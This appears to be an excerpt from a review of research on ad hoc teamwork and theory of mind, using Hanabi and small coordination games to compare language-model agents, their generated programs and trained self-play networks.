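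Suppose the piles stand at red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and Bob has no hinted cards. Alice says "4" and touches only his second-oldest card. That card is not on the chop, so the hint means "play". The yellow 4 is already on its pile and the purple 4 cannot be played yet, so Bob concludes that the card is the red, green or blue 4.

The table gives the programs' scores without and then with the written conventions.

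| Model | Bots that imitate people | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.53 / 16.92 | 7.42 / 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.60 / 17.75 | 12.38 / 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 / 17.87 | 12.09 / 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 / 18.17 | 14.87 / 20.25 |

The conventions raised scores in games with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5 to 11 points. Claude Fable 5.1's programs came within a point of the bot's average score when it plays with itself. The programs also learned to use the finesse, in which a hint to one player leads another to play an unhinted card first. In three-player games among copies of the same program, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them.

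With the bots that imitate people, the conventions made no difference on average. Two models did slightly better with the conventions and two did slightly worse. This is probably because the bots learned from players who mix and adapt conventions, many of them beyond Level 1, so the written conventions describe their play much less accurately than they describe a program that follows them.

The models may have used conventions from memory even in the games where they were not given them in writing. When questioned, they recalled 83% to 89% of the Level 1 conventions, although they applied them correctly in only 42% to 75% of worked examples. This knowledge may explain some of their lead over trained agents when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot.

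### Combining code with self-play

The programs follow conventions well but play Hanabi less skilfully than trained neural networks. To combine the two, Chirra and colleagues trained a network with high-entropy self-play and rewarded it for agreeing with a program:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta^i\big(a_{t,\text{code}}^i \mid h_t^i\big)\right].$$

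$\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the self-play loss, which is lower when the team scores more. The second term penalises the network for giving a low probability to $a_{t,\text{code}}^i$, the action the program would take after the same history. With the chosen weight, $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.02 if the network gives that action a probability of 0.9, and 0.92 if it gives it 0.01. The network can still depart from the program where doing so improves self-play enough to outweigh the penalty.

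| Policy | Self-play | Between runs | Bots that imitate people | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid with that program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with that program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

When agents from different runs play together, the hybrids score nearly as well as the best trained agents. They also outscore every other method with both kinds of bot. With the Will-Hanabi bot, they score higher than the bot does when playing with itself, because they understand its conventions and play better. This advantage disappears in larger teams. With five players, the hybrid built on GPT-6 Astra's program averaged 20.03 with the bot, compared with 20.91 for the program alone.

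The gain with the imitating bots, 3.9 points for one hybrid and 2.8 for the other, is surprising because the written conventions had not helped the programs play with these bots. The network's greater skill may explain the gain, or the program may have kept the network from learning strange habits in self-play. Training a hybrid on a program written without the conventions would help separate these explanations, but all the hybrids used programs that included them. No people played with the programs or the hybrids. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

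### Whether agreed conventions count as prior coordination

Giving both partners the same conventions seems to conflict with the assumption that an ad hoc team has no prior coordination. Chirra and colleagues argue that the usual formulation of the problem leaves out the fact that people often agree on conventions without training together. They mention Hanabi players who agree on how to read hints and soccer players who agree on who will keep goal.

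Siu and colleagues note that Hanabi players often set conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. On Board Game Arena, an online board game site, a table can display the convention its creator wants to use, and the site asks other players to respect it. In *the depth of hanabi* (2023), the player vEnhance reports that learning the H-group's basic conventions sharply raised their win rate, and that careful players can then get a perfect score more than half the time. The H-group requires its conventions to be "intuitive and easy to remember", so strangers can adopt them fairly easily.

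The two examples differ. Under the definition by Mirsky and colleagues, prior coordination means training together or assigning roles before play. Choosing a goalkeeper assigns a role, so it breaches the assumption of no prior coordination. The H-group conventions assign no roles and are open to anyone, including a designer who doesn't know who the partner will be. They are more like the message format in the drop-in soccer matches, which specified how to read a message but not what teammates would do.

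But a shared message format left most of the difficulty of drop-in soccer in place, whereas most of the difficulty in Hanabi is working out what hints mean. Agreed conventions can remove much of that difficulty, as when the scores of GPT-6 Astra's programs rose from 12.09 to 19.98. Scores with agreed conventions therefore measure how well an agent follows a known standard, and researchers should report them separately from scores with partners whose conventions the agent has to discover.

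Coordination can still be difficult after players agree on conventions. The conventions leave room for different tactics and attitudes to risk, and *the depth of hanabi* warns against following them too rigidly in harder versions of the game. A test between the two extremes would give an agent several published sets of conventions and a partner that follows one of them without announcing which. As in other ad hoc teams, the agent would have to identify its partner's type from the partner's hints and plays, but the possible types would be based on conventions that people use.

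## Whether success in Hanabi shows theory of mind

A player who works out a partner's conventions from a few hints seems to understand something about how the partner thinks. Researchers often describe Hanabi as a test of theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others. The term comes from a 1978 article about chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars and may not see why they stopped, but can infer that somebody is crossing the road.

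### Three abilities in one hint

A single hint in Hanabi can require three of the abilities in the definition. Suppose Bob holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. The red pile is empty, and the yellow pile already has its 1.

- **Tracking what a partner can see.** Alice tells Bob about the red 1 because she knows that he cannot see it himself.
- **Inferring why a partner acted.** If Alice says "red" and points to one card, Bob learns only its colour. He can infer that it is playable, because she would otherwise have little reason to mention it. He may also infer that she avoided saying "1" because he holds another 1 that he should not play.
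- **Predicting how a partner will read one's own action.** If Alice said "1", she would point to both cards, and Bob might play the yellow one and lose a life. She has to foresee this to choose the better hint.

The finesse combines all three. Bob has to foresee that Carol will mistake her red 2 for the playable white 2. He then has to conclude that Alice expects him to prevent this by playing a red 1 he has never seen. Alice has to predict Bob's reasoning before she gives the hint.

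However, a finesse alone is not enough to establish how the player arrived at it, because a player can also carry one out by following a memorised rule about when to play the newest card. GPT-6 Astra's programs managed a finesse only with written conventions.

### The argument from scarce hints

The case that Bard and colleagues make for Hanabi has three premises:

1. Players have too few hints to identify every card they need to play.
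2. To play well, they must therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content.
3. This inference concerns intentions, because the receiver has to ask why the partner gave that hint.

Bard and colleagues support the third premise with observations of human players. Even in their first game, beginners point out playable cards and confidently play cards they have only partly identified. Guides for experienced players justify conventions by describing what each player will believe. Bard and colleagues admit that the role of theory of mind is hard to quantify and do not name a score that would prove an agent has it.

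The first premise is sound, given the limit of 29 hints, but players do not always need to identify a card fully. For example, any 1 is playable at the start of the game.

The second premise holds only for very high scores. Level-one Off-Belief Learning agents take hints literally and still average almost 21 points, less than four points below the best trained agents.

The third premise is the weakest. WTFWThat, a program that uses a code similar to HatBot's, gets a perfect score in 91.5% of its five-player games. Its hints convey much more than their literal content, but the receivers decode them by arithmetic and never consider what the sender wanted. The receivers need the first ability, since they have to work out what the sender could see in the other players' hands. They don't need the other two because the designer fixed what every hint means.

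SmartBot also carefully tracks what each player knows, but it assumes that all its partners are SmartBots. With a different partner, it can conclude that one of its cards matches nothing in the deck. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their learned ACHA agents, SmartBot crashed, and the team scored zero after simple repairs. Detailed reasoning about what players know is therefore of little use if it relies on the wrong model of the partner.

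Off-Belief Learning separates the second ability from the third. A level-one agent ignores its partner's reasons for acting, but chooses hints based on how a sensible partner will respond. Higher-level agents interpret every partner as if it were an agent one level below them, and still score well with agents from other training runs. An agent can therefore do well in both self-play and inter-seed cross-play without inferring what its actual partner intends.

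### Unfamiliar partners as the test

Defenders of Hanabi can reply that the right test is the ad hoc challenge with varied partners, not these tests, because no fixed code can suit partners who use the same hint to mean different things.

Bard and colleagues mention earlier work that supports this reply. In 2015, Osawa found that simulated players that tried to recognise a partner's intentions did better than players that followed fixed strategies. A program by James Goodman won the mixed-team track of a 2018 competition partly by estimating which of several known policies its partners followed. Bard and colleagues doubt that the program would do as well with partners not built from published rules.

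The reply is right in principle, but playing well with one kind of stranger is not enough to show theory of mind. Four-level Off-Belief Learning agents do well with the bots that imitate people but very badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. They interpret every partner in the same way, so they probably do well with the imitating bots because this interpretation happens to suit those bots.

Asking an agent to predict a partner's moves is a more direct test. In the optional part of their challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues give an agent the true history of a human game up to each move and score the probability $p$ it assigns to the move the person made. The penalty is $-\log p$, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

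But predicting people well does not guarantee playing well with them. The two-player clones in the same project predicted human moves slightly better than the final bots did, yet lost all their lives far more often. A network can also learn which moves usually follow which situations without representing anyone's beliefs.

### Questions about single positions

Another approach is to stop the game and question the player. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) did this with language models in *LLM-Coordination*. They wrote 66 scenarios, with 28 from Hanabi, 25 from Overcooked and 13 from two games in which a pair of agents catches or escapes an opponent. Each has three multiple-choice questions. One tests whether the model understands the situation, one asks what the partner intends or needs, and one asks for the best next action.

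In one kitchen scenario, the partner is about to put the third and last onion in a pot, and the model has to decide what to do next. A wrong choice could come from misreading the kitchen, misjudging the partner or planning badly. The other two answers help identify the cause.

The models were best at understanding the situation, worse at reasoning about the partner, and worst at planning, where some scored below chance. They showed a similar pattern when playing the games. GPT-4 Turbo beat the trained agents in three of five Overcooked layouts, but language models struggled in Hanabi. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

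Agashe and colleagues also had models write an interpretation of the partner's actions or position before choosing a move. In the escape game, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 83% of trials with this step and 50% without it. With three trials in each of two layouts, the difference is five escapes against three and could easily be chance.

A more basic limitation is that the questions leave out cases in which two sensible partners would mean different things by the same hint. Agashe and colleagues removed ambiguous questions so that each remaining one had a clear best answer, which makes the marking fair. But a model could answer all 198 questions correctly and still assume that every partner shares its conventions.

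### Language models in nine small games

Hayler and colleagues chose games in which that assumption hurts performance. In one of their nine small games, two agents must decide who goes first through a narrow tunnel. In another, a bridge collapses if both stay on it too long. Others involve choosing the same lever or giving meaning to a signal. They tested text agents, which choose each move from a written description, and code agents, which write a policy for both players in a single answer. The instructions explained that partners might come from other models.

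Hayler and colleagues first paired text agents with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had failure rates of 4% to 53% in seven of the nine games. The researchers consider all these rates high because they expect almost no failures in games this simple.

In Cat and Dog, Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or remove the barrier, which guarantees the pair 5 points. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong. Code agents disagreed similarly. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off".

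The table gives the code agents' average scores in this game. "Same model" means programs from separate runs of one model. The last column gives scores with other models' programs when all of them received a short set of shared principles.

| Model | Self-play | Same model | Other models | Other models, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 | 4.50 |
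| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 | 4.72 |

Gemini 3 Pro's programs from different runs scored perfectly when paired with each other, but with other models' programs they scored less than the 1 point Alice could have secured by ending the game. The perfect score came from a consistent habit, so it is not evidence that the model could reason about an unfamiliar partner. Each same-model average also comes from only three pairs of programs.

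Hayler and colleagues also told text agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model that could predict its own choices should then have found a reliable code. But GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Renaming the signals or translating the game into German also changed several models' choices, although the rewards stayed the same.

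The models did much better at Hint-Guess, a game in which the hinter shows one of its own cards to indicate a target card in the guesser's hand. Suppose the guesser holds a red 1 and a blue 3, and the target is the blue 3. A hinter with a red 1 and a green 2 should show the green 2, because the guesser can reason that a hinter who meant the red 1 would have shown its own red 1. All four models gave the hint that people would choose in every such scenario, with 12 games each. They can evidently infer a partner's reasons when both players would interpret the cards the same way.

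### A failure in small Hanabi

The researchers also tried Hanabi with three colours, three numbers, three hint tokens and one life. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 points that a network trained with high entropy achieves.

In one game, the yellow 1 was already on its pile. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which Gemini 3 Pro had pointed out earlier, and had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini said "1" to identify the new card, but the hint applied to both cards. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would not give hints about useless cards, concluded that both were playable and played the older one. That was the yellow 1, so the team lost its only life.

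GPT-5.2 did reason about its partner's intentions here, but it assumed Gemini was following the Good Touch Principle, by which every hinted card should eventually be playable. Gemini was not following it, and had failed to consider that GPT-5.2 might read the hint this way. Both models needed to allow for more than one kind of partner.

Better scores in larger Hanabi games do not necessarily show that a model can reason about its partners. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ramesh and colleagues in which stronger language models scored higher when playing with one another, reaching about 15 points. A separate program supplied some of the deductions, and teams that lost all their lives kept their points, so the scores do not measure reasoning about partners alone.

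### Why the failures are hard to interpret

Hayler and colleagues caution that failures in Cat and Dog could come from weak theory of mind or from not noticing that no shared convention exists, and they think both contribute. Attitudes to risk may matter too. Gemini identified the choice of signal as arbitrary but used the light anyway to avoid losing 5 points, although signalling is worthwhile only if Bob understands the signal more than 75% of the time.

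The results with the shared principles are inconclusive. The handwritten version tells agents to avoid any signal they could swap for an equivalent one, and any division of roles that two identical players could reverse. Text agents given these instructions always removed the barrier in Cat and Dog. Perhaps they could reason about Bob once somebody pointed out the missing convention, but the principles also nearly specify the answer.

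The same principles made agents too cautious in a ten-round version of the game, in which partners can establish a code from feedback. Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 95.8 to 50, the score a pair gets by revealing the answer every time. An automated search produced a shorter principle, which is to choose actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This is close to the third ability, written as an instruction, and it helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten principles did. Neither the handwritten principles nor the shorter one improved scores in small Hanabi.

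Newer models removed the barrier more often when the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to high, but the gains varied. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% to 74% and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. With GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because its reasoning more often led it to assume that its partner shared a convention.

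### Why coding agents do better

Chirra and colleagues got much better results from coding agents, but they changed several things at once. They used newer models, let the models test and revise their programs for up to two hours, and chose larger games. GPT-6 Astra did well in most of these games even without testing, so revision cannot explain the whole improvement. Running old and new models on the nine small games, with and without revision, would help separate the causes.

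Some of the programs model their partners. One by GPT-6 Astra implements the third ability in a few lines of code, by tracking how a cook might interpret its markers. But such programs can't be distinguished by high scores alone from ones that succeed because their authors share habits, as Gemini 3 Pro's programs did in Cat and Dog.

### What an experiment would have to vary

To distinguish partner modelling from shared habits, an experiment has to change the partner while keeping the situation the same. In Hanabi, the agent could receive the same hint about its oldest card from a partner who means "play" and from one who means "save". An agent with a fixed habit will interpret the hint the same way both times, so it will misread one of the partners.

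The agent also needs evidence about which partner it has. The ten sample games in the ad hoc challenge could provide this, with a control in which the games come from somebody else. Let $S_{\text{own}}$ be the agent's average score after watching its actual partner, and $S_{\text{other}}$ its score after watching a different one. The difference

$$\Delta = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{other}}$$

is zero for an agent that ignores the samples, however well its habits happen to suit the partner.

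Shuffling the labels separately for each player removes another source of accidental agreement. Hayler and colleagues made a similar change to the ten-round game, so that Alice's buttons trigger signals in an order neither player knows. Code agents from different models averaged 51 points with this change and 25 without it. The averages are imprecise, but the difference makes sense because programs that cannot rely on alphabetical order have to learn from feedback. A pair can earn about 51 points just by revealing the answer every round.

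Agents may fail because they don't notice that a convention is missing. Researchers could test this by telling half of them that none exists, without recommending an action. If those agents stopped failing, weak reasoning about partners would be a less likely cause of the failures.

An agent could still pass these tests by matching its partner to a stored type, without considering what the partner knows. Changing what the partner can see would test for that. Suppose that, in the finesse, the simulator hides Bob's hand from Alice and tells all the players so, and Alice gives Carol the same hint about her 2. Bob should no longer infer that he holds the red 1, because Alice could not have known it. An agent that had only memorised the finesse would play its newest card anyway.
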